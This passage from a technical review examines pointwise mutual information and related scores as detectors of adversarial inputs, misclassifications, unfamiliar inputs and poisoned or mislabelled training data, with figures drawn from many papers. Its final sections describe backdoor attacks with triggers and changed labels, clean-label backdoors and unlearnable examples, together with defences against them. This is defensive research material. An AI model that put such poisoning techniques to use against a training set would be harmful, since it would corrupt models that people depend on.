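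Nearly all the estimators became more biased and more variable as the MI rose. Contrastive estimates varied least but were badly biased, because they cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size. For a batch of 128, this cap is 4.85 nats, less than half of the highest true value. The estimators that Tsai and colleagues propose had much lower bias, and among them the probabilistic classifier and density-ratio fitting varied least. Estimates from the NWJ and Donsker-Varadhan bounds had large bias and variance.

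In the benchmark, an older method also trains its network with the Jensen-Shannon objective, but then inserts the output into the NWJ bound instead of averaging it. Its MI estimates varied more, and Tsai and colleagues attribute the extra variance to the NWJ step. The network's individual scores may therefore be better than a poor MI estimate suggests.

Most of this range doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, because the MI between an input and one of ten labels cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats. Only the first stage of the benchmark is comparable. Tsai and colleagues cite a result by Song and Ermon that the variance of the NWJ and Donsker-Varadhan estimates grows at least in proportion to the exponential of the MI, which is about 10 at 2.3 nats and about 22,000 at 10 nats. With 1,000 classes the limit is 6.9 nats, so the choice of estimator would matter more.

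### Accurate on average, inaccurate for single pairs

The benchmark measures only the average PMI, in which overestimates and underestimates can cancel. Tsai and colleagues' convergence theorem also covers only the average, not the estimate for any particular pair. It establishes that some network exists whose average estimate is close to the true MI, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size.

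*On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. A PMI profile is the distribution of PMI values over all the pairs that occur, and its mean is the MI. Czyż and colleagues drew 5,000 points from a mixture of four Gaussians with one-dimensional x and y, for which they could calculate the PMI of every pair. They trained networks on half of the points and tested them on the rest.

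The true MI was 0.36 nats, and three neural estimators gave 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35. The profiles also matched closely for the two methods that allow the comparison. But the networks' scores did not match the true PMI well when Czyż and colleagues plotted them against each other point by point. They suggest that the errors lie mainly in regions with little data, which hardly affect a histogram or an average.

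This is discouraging for the detector, because pairs with low dependency are by definition rare among real pairs, and altered inputs are rarer still. The problem had only two dimensions and thousands of examples, so there is little reason to expect better results on images. But a detector can work with a distorted score as long as bad pairs still rank below good ones.

The values that Tsai and colleagues report for matching words also look unreliable as ratios. The estimated PMI between the audio and the text of "depths" is 15.22, a ratio of about 4 million, and with one unrelated word it is −161.74. A training set of 32,622 words is too small to establish ratios of that size. The estimates still ranked the words correctly in most trials.

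### When the two distributions barely overlap

Density-ratio estimation is known to fail when the two distributions are far apart. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this the density-chasm problem. When real and comparison samples are very easy to tell apart, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the ratio poorly. Rhodes et al. observed this when the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. Their simplest example used a model with one adjustable parameter and two Gaussians, one a million times narrower than the other. The estimate was still far off with 10,000 samples, and reducing the error linearly required exponentially more data.

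To address this, they build intermediate datasets that change gradually from one distribution to the other, estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and multiply the ratios. *Bounds on Lp errors in density ratio estimation via f-divergence loss functions* (2024) supports their diagnosis with a lower bound on the error that includes a term exponential in the KL divergence.

The distributions of real and shuffled input-label pairs cannot be very far apart, because the KL divergence between them is the mutual information between input and label, which is at most 2.3 nats with ten classes. One shuffled pair in ten has the right label, so every kind of real pair also appears among the shuffled ones.

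The real data can still cover the shuffled pairs poorly, because many of those pairs hardly ever occur in reality. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a shuffled copy contains about 500 cat photos labelled "dog". If the true ratio for such pairs is 0.01, the real data should contain about five of them, and if it is 0.001, probably none or one. The dataset is too small to tell 0.001 from 0.0001, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would reject pairs with either ratio.

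Unequal sample sizes are a more practical concern. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites numerical experiments by Awaya and colleagues in which classifier-based ratios were severely biased when the two samples differed in size or overlapped poorly. Using equal numbers of real and shuffled pairs avoids the size imbalance and takes almost no extra effort.

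### The detector, step by step

The 2020 suggestion implies a procedure like this:

1. Divide a set of clean, labelled inputs into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Shuffle the labels of the training part and train an estimator on the real and shuffled pairs.
3. Run the target classifier on the held-out inputs and compute each input's estimated dependency with the label it receives.
4. For each label, choose a threshold that rejects an acceptable share of these clean inputs, such as 5%.
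5. In use, let the target classifier assign a label to each new input, compute the estimated dependency of that pair, and reject the input if the score is below the threshold for that label.

Suppose 1,000 held-out images receive the label "dog". Placing the threshold just above the 50th-lowest score gives a false positive rate of about 5%. If that score is 2.1, an altered cat picture that the target classifier calls "dog" is rejected if it scores 0.3 and accepted if it scores 4. The 2.1 does not have to be a correct ratio, because the threshold depends only on how the scores rank.

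The thresholds are set on held-out pairs because a network usually gives higher scores to pairs it has trained on, so thresholds based on the training pairs would be too high and reject too many new inputs. The held-out part also has to be large. With 1,000 held-out scores for "dog" and a target false positive rate of 1%, the threshold would depend on the ten lowest scores, and the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 0.4% and 1.6%.

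Step 3 uses the target classifier's labels because the detector will check those labels later. Some will be wrong even on clean inputs. An operator who is willing to reject these misclassified inputs could set the thresholds using only the correctly classified images, but would then have to count the rejected mistakes separately.

The estimator may closely resemble the target classifier. For the word data, Tsai and colleagues computed f as the product of two vectors, one for each half of the pair. If one half is a class label, its vector is a set of weights, and the estimator becomes an image network with one output per label. Classifiers usually have this design, but with a softmax over all the outputs instead of a sigmoid on each. If both networks train on the same images, they may well rely on the same fine patterns and fail on the same attacks.

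### When every label scores low

An input's learned scores don't have to average 1 over the labels, as its exact scores do. The probabilistic classifier, for example, produces each label's score separately, so a network trained on animals might give every label a score of 0.2, or of 6, for a photo of a bicycle.

In the first case, the detector would reject the bicycle whatever label the target classifier gave it. That would be useful, but training doesn't encourage it, because every training input belongs to one of the classes. The second case is equally consistent with the training data, and the detector would then accept the bicycle with any label.

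The operator can restore the identity by dividing each score by the weighted average over all labels. If ten equally common labels all score 0.2, each score becomes 1, and the same happens if they all score 6. The division also removes the unknown c(x) of contrastive training. But the detector can then no longer reject an input for fitting no label. The better choice probably depends on whether altered inputs tend to lower all the scores together, which needs to be tested.

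### Scores away from the training data

Both sets of training pairs contain only clean images, so p and q in the expression p log h + q log(1 − h) are practically zero for an altered image. Training therefore hardly constrains the network's output for such an image.

In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of ratio estimation across the sciences, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain that ratio models work well where there are data but extrapolate without constraint elsewhere. They warn against treating missing overlap as merely thin overlap. Regularization can stabilize a high-variance estimate, but it cannot supply information that the samples lack. They add that a network's score needs separate calibration checks before anyone interprets it as a ratio.

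The usual remedies for poor overlap do not help here. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) lists several, including intermediate distributions, and notes that all of them need samples from both distributions. The detector's samples both come from clean images, so neither covers altered ones. Adding altered images to the training data would cover some of them, but the operator would have to choose which attacks to include.

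Extrapolation can be accurate. A network may score a slightly altered cat picture much as it scores the original, in which case the detector works. But a good result on held-out clean pairs is not evidence that the network extrapolates accurately, and the thresholds in step 4 control only the false positive rate, with no guarantee about the share of attacks the detector catches.

### The nearest experiment

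A limited literature search found no published test of exactly this detector, though it did not go through the papers that cite Tsai and colleagues. The closest experiment it found is by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*. They trained a dependency estimator on clean images and the target classifier's outputs for them. They then took 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, altered them with PGD and two other attacks, and compared the average estimated dependency of three kinds of pairs:

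| Image | Classifier's output for | Average estimated dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | the clean image | highest |
| Altered | the altered image | in between |
| Clean | the altered image | lowest |

The altered images scored lower with their own outputs than the clean images did with theirs, as the 2020 suggestion predicts. The last row approximates the score that the detector would give an altered cat picture if the alteration had no effect on the estimator. The actual score was clearly higher, so the alteration also raised the estimated dependency with the wrong output, although the attacks targeted only the classifier.

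The experiment does not directly test detection. Zhou and colleagues report average scores but no detection rates, so the scores of clean and altered images may overlap heavily. They also paired images with the full set of logits, whereas the detector would use a single label. An attack can produce unusual logits, which might lower the score even if the label alone would not.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a target classifier that had undergone adversarial training. An estimator trained only on clean images again gave lower average scores to altered images, but they call the difference "relatively insignificant". They obtained a larger gap by training the estimator to give high scores to clean images and low scores to successful attacks. This differs from the 2020 proposal because the estimator learns what particular attacks look like.

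Zhou and colleagues wanted a more robust classifier rather than a detector, but one of their comparisons bears on the idea that high dependency indicates a trustworthy label. With adversarial training alone, their classifier labelled 42.38% of PGD-altered CIFAR-10 images correctly. When training also raised the estimated MI between altered images and their outputs, accuracy fell to 40.76%. Their explanation is that raising this MI can also strengthen the output's dependence on the attacker's changes.

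## Tests on ordinary mistakes and unfamiliar inputs

A detector in everyday use will encounter far more ordinary problems than attacks. For example, a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" may label a blurred but unaltered cat photo "dog", or it may receive a photo of an airplane, for which neither label is correct. Detecting the first kind of problem is called misclassification detection, or failure prediction, and detecting the second is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Scores close to pointwise dependency work well for misclassification detection and much less well for OOD detection.

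### PMI, PVI and PSI as measures of confidence

Wongso, Ghosh and Motani (2025), in *Pointwise Information Measures as Confidence Estimators in Deep Neural Networks*, compared how well PMI, pointwise V-information (PVI) and pointwise sliced mutual information (PSI) indicate whether a network's label is right. They applied these scores to standard computer-vision models without changing the models' design or training.

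PVI comes from *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), which defines it as

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Here g′ is a model trained to predict the label from the input, and g is a model of the same kind trained on an empty input, so it can learn only how common each label is. V is the family of allowed models. If g′ gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and cats are one of ten equally common classes, the PVI is log₂(0.95/0.1), or about 3.25 bits. PVI is the log of the ratio p(y|x)/p(y) from the exact analysis, with two learned models in place of the true probabilities. With unlimited data and no restriction on the family of models, PVI would equal PMI.

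PSI builds on sliced mutual information, which Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021), in *Sliced Mutual Information*, proposed because ordinary MI is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions. Their method projects the data onto random directions, computes MI from the resulting single numbers and averages over the directions. The version for one input and one label is

PSI(x,y) = average over directions θ of log [ p(θ·x | y) / p(θ·x) ]

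where θ·x is the position of the input along direction θ. Each term is an ordinary PMI in one dimension, so a histogram is enough to estimate it.

The drawback is that most directions may carry little information about the label. Suppose that cats lie on the left of a plane and dogs on the right. A horizontal projection separates them perfectly, and a vertical one gives a PMI of 0 for every pair. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the one that separates the classes. Sliced MI also changes when the data are rescaled. Stretching the horizontal axis a hundredfold makes almost every projection separate the classes, so sliced MI rises even though the data contain no more information about the label. Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Slicing*, call the measure highly susceptible to data manipulation. *Laplace Sample Information*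 (2025) points out that sliced MI does not satisfy the information-processing inequality, the rule that processing an input cannot add information about its label, and suggests that this makes PSI less expressive.

In failure prediction, Wongso and colleagues found that PVI consistently beat PMI, PSI and the existing methods that work on a finished network. They also tested calibration, which means that labels given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. There PVI matched softmax with temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the logits by one fitted number. A detector mainly needs wrong labels to rank below right ones, which is a separate property. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that most methods for improving confidence estimates make misclassified inputs harder to detect. According to the conference summary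 of *Pointwise Information Measures as Confidence Estimators in Deep Neural Networks*, replacing softmax outputs with PVI in existing methods can improve them further.

Wongso and colleagues explain the ranking by how the three scores respond to transformations of the data, how fast their estimates converge, and how sensitive they are to geometry, including the margin (the distance between an input and the boundary between classes). They conclude that PVI offers the most balanced trade-off.

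If two equally common classes do not overlap, every input has an exact pointwise dependency of 2 with its correct label, however close it is to the boundary. But a trained classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary. PVI from a simple model, such as one that can only separate the classes with a straight line, rises with distance from that line and so gives some warning. PSI can also respond to margin. *Using Sliced Mutual Information to Study Memorization and Generalization* (Wongso, Ghosh and Motani) shows that sliced MI between a network's features and the labels can reflect it, though the uninformative directions probably weaken that signal.

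PVI's good result is encouraging for a dependency detector, but it shouldn't be attributed to the division by p(y). If the classes were equally common and g′ were the target classifier, PVI would rank inputs exactly as softmax confidence does, so any advantage must come from using a different model for g′ or from unequal class frequencies. But a model whose predictions differ usefully from the target classifier's on blurred photos may still make the same predictions on attacks, and the comparison's abstract mentions no adversarial or OOD inputs.

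### Different scores lead on the two tasks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested 20 scores on both tasks. They trained classifiers on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. The classifiers were either VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, or a vision transformer (ViT) fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The unfamiliar images came from six other sets, including house numbers, textures and photographs of places. They used a separate image-text model to measure how far each set was from the training classes, and grouped the sets into near, middle and far.

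They compared unfamiliar images only with familiar images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so that ordinary mistakes would not affect the measure of how well each score detected unfamiliar images. They then looked for groups of leading scores with no statistically significant differences between them.

| Inputs to catch | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on the ViT |
|---|---|---|
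| Familiar but misclassified | Softmax confidence, generalized entropy, learned confidence | Softmax confidence, generalized entropy |
| Unfamiliar, near | Energy, largest logit | No single family |
| Unfamiliar, middle | Similarity to class prototypes, distance to decision boundary, energy | Reconstruction error |
| Unfamiliar, far | Similarity to class prototypes, distance to decision boundary, nearest neighbours | Residuals, normalized likelihood (pNML) |

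Softmax confidence is the closest of these scores to the pointwise dependency r, because with M equally common classes it equals the classifier's estimate of r divided by M. It is the best at detecting ordinary mistakes with both designs. Most of the methods that do best on unfamiliar images use information that a dependency score leaves out.

The energy score shows this most directly. Apart from its sign, it is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, which the PMI formula for a classifier subtracts from the logit of the assigned label. In a two-class problem, an image with logits of 12 and 9 and another with logits of 3 and 0 both have a softmax probability of 0.95 for the first label and an estimated r of 1.91, so a dependency detector gives them the same score. The logarithms of their summed exponentials are about 12.05 and 3.05, so an energy detector would rate the second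 image as much more suspicious. The largest logit, the other leading score on nearby images, also depends on the overall level of the logits.

The reconstruction and residual scores use a network's features, the numbers in its last layer before the logits. Reconstruction error measures how poorly a few main directions in the training features reproduce the features of a new image. The ViM score measures, among other things, the part of the features that has no effect on the logits, which may be the part where an airplane differs from every cat and dog.

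Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the network's representation matters more than the design of the score. They trained a simple predictor on VGG-13 to shortlist scores based on how tightly a network's features cluster by class, then applied it to ResNet-18, another convolutional design. On nearby unfamiliar images, the best shortlisted score was 1.02 points worse than the best available score on their error measure, while the strongest fixed score was 2.07 points worse. In a larger study of pretrained vision models, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) found that the performance of detectors based on Mahalanobis distance, a distance to class centres adjusted for the spread of the features, also varied widely with the representation. A good result for a dependency detector on one network would therefore need to be repeated on others.

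### The wrong-question argument

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a better score will not fix OOD detection that relies on an ordinary classifier. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate cats from dogs. An airplane may have one of those features, and the classifier may then call it a cat with high confidence. Confidence scores measure uncertainty about which known label is right, and distance scores measure whether the features are unusual, but neither measures whether the input came from another distribution.

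In a small experiment, they used a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. It labelled 95% of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, since the network had not been trained to tell them apart. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

Larger models had similar problems. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. With scores based on the logits, this also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average. Familiar images were also mistaken for unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photos show several objects, which makes the network's prediction less certain, and the logit-based scores barely separated these photos from unfamiliar ones (an AUROC of about 60%).

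One of their text examples is less persuasive. They trained a language model to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on pairs from the SNLI dataset. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, the detector also accepted more than 95% of the SNLI pairs. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have labelled many of its pairs correctly, and a detector meant to catch wrong labels does not fail by accepting those.

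Measuring the model's uncertainty about its own parameters, as Smith and Gal did with mutual information, does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues point out that with enough training data this uncertainty nearly vanishes, even though the model can still receive unfamiliar inputs such as airplanes. In their test with three classes, OOD detection got worse as they added familiar training images. Schweighofer et al. (2025), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, also report limitations of such measures on OOD data.

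### Does the argument apply to a dependency score?

An airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs can still get a high score. Suppose that its features make "cat" 49 times as likely as "dog" in a balanced two-class problem. The posterior for "cat" is then 0.98, and the pointwise dependency between the airplane and "cat" is 1.96, out of a maximum of 2. Better estimation would not help flag the airplane, because exact scores cannot be low for every label.

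A network can give an unfamiliar image low scores for every label, but ordinary training does not encourage this. The real and shuffled pairs contain the same images, so the network never needs to learn what makes an image familiar. An estimator may also be wrong about rare values, even where it has some data. *Beyond Normal* (2023) trained one on 5,000 points and compared its output with the true PMI. The two matched well for normally distributed data where there were data points, but the estimator did not learn the correct PMI for the most heavy-tailed distributions, which produce extreme values more often.

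An adversarial example, by contrast, does belong to one of the known classes. If an altered cat picture is labelled "dog", it makes sense to ask whether that label fits better than the others, so the wrong-question argument does not rule out the 2020 suggestion in principle. The argument still applies to the estimator, because a network keeps the features that help with its training task, and these may not include those that would distinguish an altered cat from a natural dog.

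An operator could add unrelated images with random labels to the shuffled pairs, so that the estimator learns to give them low scores. Li and colleagues tested a similar remedy on classifiers, adding an "anything else" class. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the added class. The network recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. An estimator trained to reject particular attacks, such as Zhou and colleagues' estimator, may likewise fail on new ones.

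Outlier exposure, the other remedy, trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of unrelated images. It improved detection of new classes on most benchmarks, but it lowered accuracy on familiar classes by more than 10% under changed conditions, such as added noise. A separate estimator would not affect the target classifier's accuracy, but the detector might still reject noisy photos that the classifier had labelled correctly.

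### The best reply

The argument proves that an ordinary classifier offers no guarantee on unfamiliar inputs, but not that detectors will usually fail. Some detectors work well without training on any unfamiliar examples. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes a detector for text that scores an input by a distance computed from a language model's internal representation. On text summarization, the detector reached AUROCs of 93.5% to 98.9%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar texts, it missed between 3% and 30% of unfamiliar ones.

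Some reported failures may also come from errors in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that counted one of the classifier's training classes as unfamiliar. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. However, the paper presents its finding as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, and also finds a gap between detectors with information about the unfamiliar data and those without it.

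That gap is central to the dispute. To estimate the best achievable result, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images by their features, and they call its remaining error irreducible. Even with DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the error was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a set chosen to be close to ImageNet. "Irreducible" seems too strong, because a nonlinear detector might do better with the same features, and one that also had access to earlier layers might use information missing from the last layer.

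Li and colleagues' evidence on choosing features is harder to answer. When they used the unfamiliar images to select the most useful directions in the features, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. Wide pretraining helps, as they accept, because it gives a network more features to work with, but the operator still doesn't know which of them will matter for the next unfamiliar input.

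These successes offer only limited support for a dependency detector. They show that a network's features can carry a useful signal of unfamiliarity, but AP-OOD measures that signal with a distance, and a dependency score has no distance term.

### Plain likelihood and why it fails

Li and colleagues cite several studies from 2018 and 2019 in which generative models trained on familiar images gave unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. A detector that uses such a model to estimate p(x), the probability of the input, and rejects images with a low value could therefore miss unfamiliar images.

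Part of the explanation is that p(x) is a density, and the point of highest density need not look like a typical sample. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 values follows an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The image with the highest density is 0 everywhere, a uniform grey. But nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 55 (the square root of 3,072) from that point, and they look like noise. A detector that scored images by their density would give the grey image the best score, although the distribution would almost never produce one like it.

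Density also depends on how one writes down the data. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every value has a density of 1. If we record x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2x), which is 50 for x = 0.01 and about 0.56 for x = 0.9. The inputs are the same, but a detector based on density would now treat the first as far more ordinary than the second.

Even a perfect model of p(x) may not be the best detector of unfamiliar inputs. In an example by Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of familiar inputs falls equally on either side of 0, so a detector that uses it rejects familiar inputs at −2 as readily as it rejects inputs at +2. Its AUROC is 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, would rank inputs by how far right they lie and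 reach 92.1%, the best possible.

They found the same conflict in real data. When they modelled ImageNet features with one Gaussian per class and deliberately made the fit worse, OOD detection improved steadily. Among generative models trained on photographs of faces, those that fitted faces better were not consistently better at rejecting CIFAR-10 images.

### Does dividing by p(x) help?

The dependency score p(x|y)/p(x) avoids part of this failure. If a plain grey image is a million times as probable as a normal photo in every class, p(x) is a million times higher too. The factor cancels, so an image does not score higher merely because it is smooth or simple. Recording the data differently also multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

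Unfortunately, the same cancellation removes the evidence that an image is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues show that a detector needs the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), where p(x|OOD) is the probability of the input among unfamiliar inputs. This ratio has the same denominator as pointwise dependency and also doesn't depend on how the data are recorded. But its numerator requires knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, and p(x|y) is no substitute for it.

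An operator could instead run two checks, one for whether the label fits and one for whether the input is familiar. Li and colleagues tried simply adding softmax confidence to Mahalanobis distance after putting both on a common scale. The sum beat either score alone for some networks on images of textures, but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs.

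## Tests on mislabelled and poisoned training data

A dependency score used on a training set has to handle accidental labelling errors and several kinds of attack, which may change the label, the image or both.

A label-flipping attack changes only the labels. A backdoor attack adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and gives them a label of the attacker's choice, so that the trained model returns this label whenever the trigger appears. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already have the chosen label. Unlearnable examples also keep their correct labels, but all the images contain slight alterations that make a model trained on them perform badly on normal images. People can alter their photographs in this way to stop others from training on them.

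The expected score depends on the estimator's training data. Suppose an attacker puts a trigger on 500 CIFAR-10 training images from each of nine classes and relabels all 4,500 as "airplane". An estimator trained on clean images should give one of the relabelled cat pictures a score near 0. An estimator trained on the poisoned dataset could learn that every image with the trigger is an "airplane". Since 9,500 of the 50,000 images now have that label, the picture's score would be 1/0.19, or about 5.3, the highest possible for this label.

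| Bad data | Score if the estimator learned from clean data | Score if it learned from the bad dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Random label errors or flips | Low | Low |
| Systematic label errors or flips | Low | Possibly above 1 |
| Backdoor with changed labels | Low | High |
| Clean-label backdoor | High | High |
| Unlearnable examples | Usually high | High |

### PVI and label errors

In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta used PVI, which approximates PMI using two trained models, to look for label errors in text. They fine-tuned the language model BERT-base on datasets including SNLI, which contains pairs of sentences, and CoLA, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. They then computed the PVI of held-out examples and examined the ten with the lowest values in each of these two datasets.

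Some of these labels were wrong. One SNLI pair was labelled as entailment, although the first sentence describes a laughing woman and the second states that she is not laughing. Its PVI was −7.90 bits, a ratio of about 1/240. In CoLA, "Cynthia chewed." was labelled ungrammatical and had a PVI of −3.51. But the lowest score in CoLA, −4.62, belonged to "Wash you!", which was correctly labelled ungrammatical. BERT had misclassified all ten CoLA sentences, so a low PVI shows that the model's prediction differs from the label, and either may be wrong.

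Ethayarajh and colleagues do not report what share of label errors PVI detects. They found lower average scores where human annotators disagreed, so filtering out low scores would also remove ambiguous examples. Scores from different models correlated above 0.80 on SNLI but only at 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, so two operators using different models could remove quite different CoLA sentences.

*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) uses a closely related method that ranks held-out examples by the model's loss on the given label. This loss is PVI with the sign reversed and without the correction for how common the label is.

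Yang and Weng tested a nearest-neighbour estimator of PMI on handwritten digits. It finds the nearest images with the same label and, in effect, counts how many images of any label lie within the same distance. A 7 labelled "3" is far from the real 3s and has many 7s closer to it, which lowers its score. Random noise and small rotations barely changed the scores, but distortions that made a digit unrecognizable lowered them sharply. Training on the highest-scoring examples improved accuracy by up to 15% over training on a random selection. The test used only MNIST and a simple classifier, and random selection is a weak baseline.

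### Errors that follow a pattern

Random errors are the easiest to catch. Suppose that 40% of the labels in a dataset with ten equally common classes are wrong. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes, the probability that a cat picture has a particular wrong label is 0.044, and the exact score of that pair is 0.44. If every mislabelled cat is called "deer", the probability is 0.4 and the score is 4. The correct label has a score of 6 in both cases. A threshold of 1 would catch all the random errors but none of the systematic ones. A threshold of 5 would catch the systematic errors too, but only with accurate score estimates and some idea of how many labels are wrong.

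*VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested several detectors on CIFAR-10 with each of these two kinds of error at a rate of 40%. SimiFeat-V, which compares each label with those of similar images, found 98.8% of random errors but only 59.7% of systematic ones, and its false positive rate rose from 4.1% to 7.4%. CORES found 92.1% of random errors but only 5.4% of systematic ones. Confident learning, a widely used method based on a classifier's predicted probabilities for held-out examples, found 85.1% and 82.5%. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports an audit of a trained model that separated right from wrong labels better than confident learning in every run with systematic errors.

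Real errors seem to be harder to find than either artificial kind. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that a human review of 40,000 test pages from a dataset of scanned documents found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8%. Confident learning with its default settings found less than a quarter of these. A simpler rule, flagging every page where the model disagreed with the label, found 23.5% to 38.4% of them, depending on the model, but about half or more of the flagged pages had correct labels. One likely reason for the missed errors is that a model trained on the dataset learns the annotators' habits along with the categories.

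*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examines backdoors that an attacker creates by changing only the labels of images. One of its detectors measures how many of an image's nearest neighbours have a different label. This is close to a dependency score, because the share of neighbours with the same label is a rough estimate of p(y|x).

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Recall at a false positive rate of 5% | Recall at 2% |
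|---|---|---|
| Trucks to deer | 93.5% | 75.0% |
| Dogs to cats | 81.9% | 38.8% |

Dogs look more like cats than trucks look like deer, so a cat label on a dog picture stands out less. In both attacks, more than half of the flagged images were clean, even at a false positive rate of 5%. The operator also needed 1,000 images with trustworthy labels to set these thresholds, and the threat model in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* does not assume that anyone has such images.

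### Unique information has the opposite sign

In *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information*, Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021) used an information measure to score a training set that included adversarial images. They first fine-tuned a pretrained network on 1,000 pictures of cats and dogs. They then altered 10% of the pictures with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction that increases the loss, and kept only alterations that fooled the network. They replaced the originals with these versions and scored all 1,000 pictures using a new network. On average, the altered pictures scored as more informative than the normal ones.

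This may look like evidence against the 2020 suggestion, but "informative" has another meaning here. The measure is the effect of one training example on the trained network:

unique information = ½ × average over new inputs of ‖f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x)‖²

Here f is the network trained on all the examples and f₋ᵢ is the network trained without example i. To avoid retraining the network 1,000 times, Harutyunyan and colleagues estimate the difference with a linear approximation.

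PMI measures how much an image reveals about its label, while unique information measures how much an image-label pair adds to the rest of the training set. An ordinary cat photo labelled "cat" has high PMI but very little unique information, because the network can learn the same thing from hundreds of similar photos. If the photo is labelled "dog", its PMI is low and its unique information is high, because the network has to memorize the exception. Harutyunyan and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the examples in three datasets and confirmed that the mislabelled examples had more unique information on average in all three. A PMI filter removes the examples with the lowest scores, but doing the same with unique information would remove the most typical pictures and keep the mislabelled ones.

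Correct but rare examples also have high unique information. In a test with 4,000 dogs and 200 cats in a single class called "pets", the cats scored higher on average than the dogs, although every label was right. A dependency score could also wrongly flag the cats if its estimator was trained on too few of them, but an exact score would not.

Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that the measure can detect adversarial examples. They show the distribution of scores but give no detection or false positive rate, so the evidence is thin. The scores also vary with the network, with a correlation of only about 0.36 between runs that differed in the starting values of the final layer. Most importantly for the 2020 proposal, the altered pictures kept their correct cat and dog labels in the training set instead of getting the wrong labels the first network had predicted. The experiment therefore does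 not test whether an altered picture of a cat has a low dependency with the label "dog".

### Backdoors with changed labels

A backdoor attack that changes labels creates mismatched pairs, such as a cat picture labelled "airplane", which an independent model can detect. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' detector, VDC, uses one language model to write questions about the label, such as whether the object is designed to fly, and a second model to answer them from the image. It rejects the pair if fewer than half of the answers fit the label. This share of fitting answers tests the same thing as a dependency score whose estimator was not trained on the poisoned dataset, though it isn't a probability ratio.

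On CIFAR-10, with 4,500 poisoned images and six kinds of trigger, VDC found 99.91% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 2.75% of the clean ones. Models trained on the remaining images returned the attacker's label for 1.63% of images with a trigger, compared with 98.00% without filtering. With only 450 poisoned images, the detection rates were almost the same, but VDC wrongly flagged about 1,360 clean images, three times the number of poisoned ones. That may be acceptable when cleaning a training set, where the only harm is losing some data.

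*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a score much closer to PMI. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, gives each image a probability for each possible label, and the score is −log p(y|x) for the label in the dataset. When the classes are equally common, this score is a constant minus the estimated PMI. The method treats the 10% of images with the highest scores as suspicious, along with a second group chosen by another rule. Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, including some that keep the correct labels, the full defence reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 0.2%.

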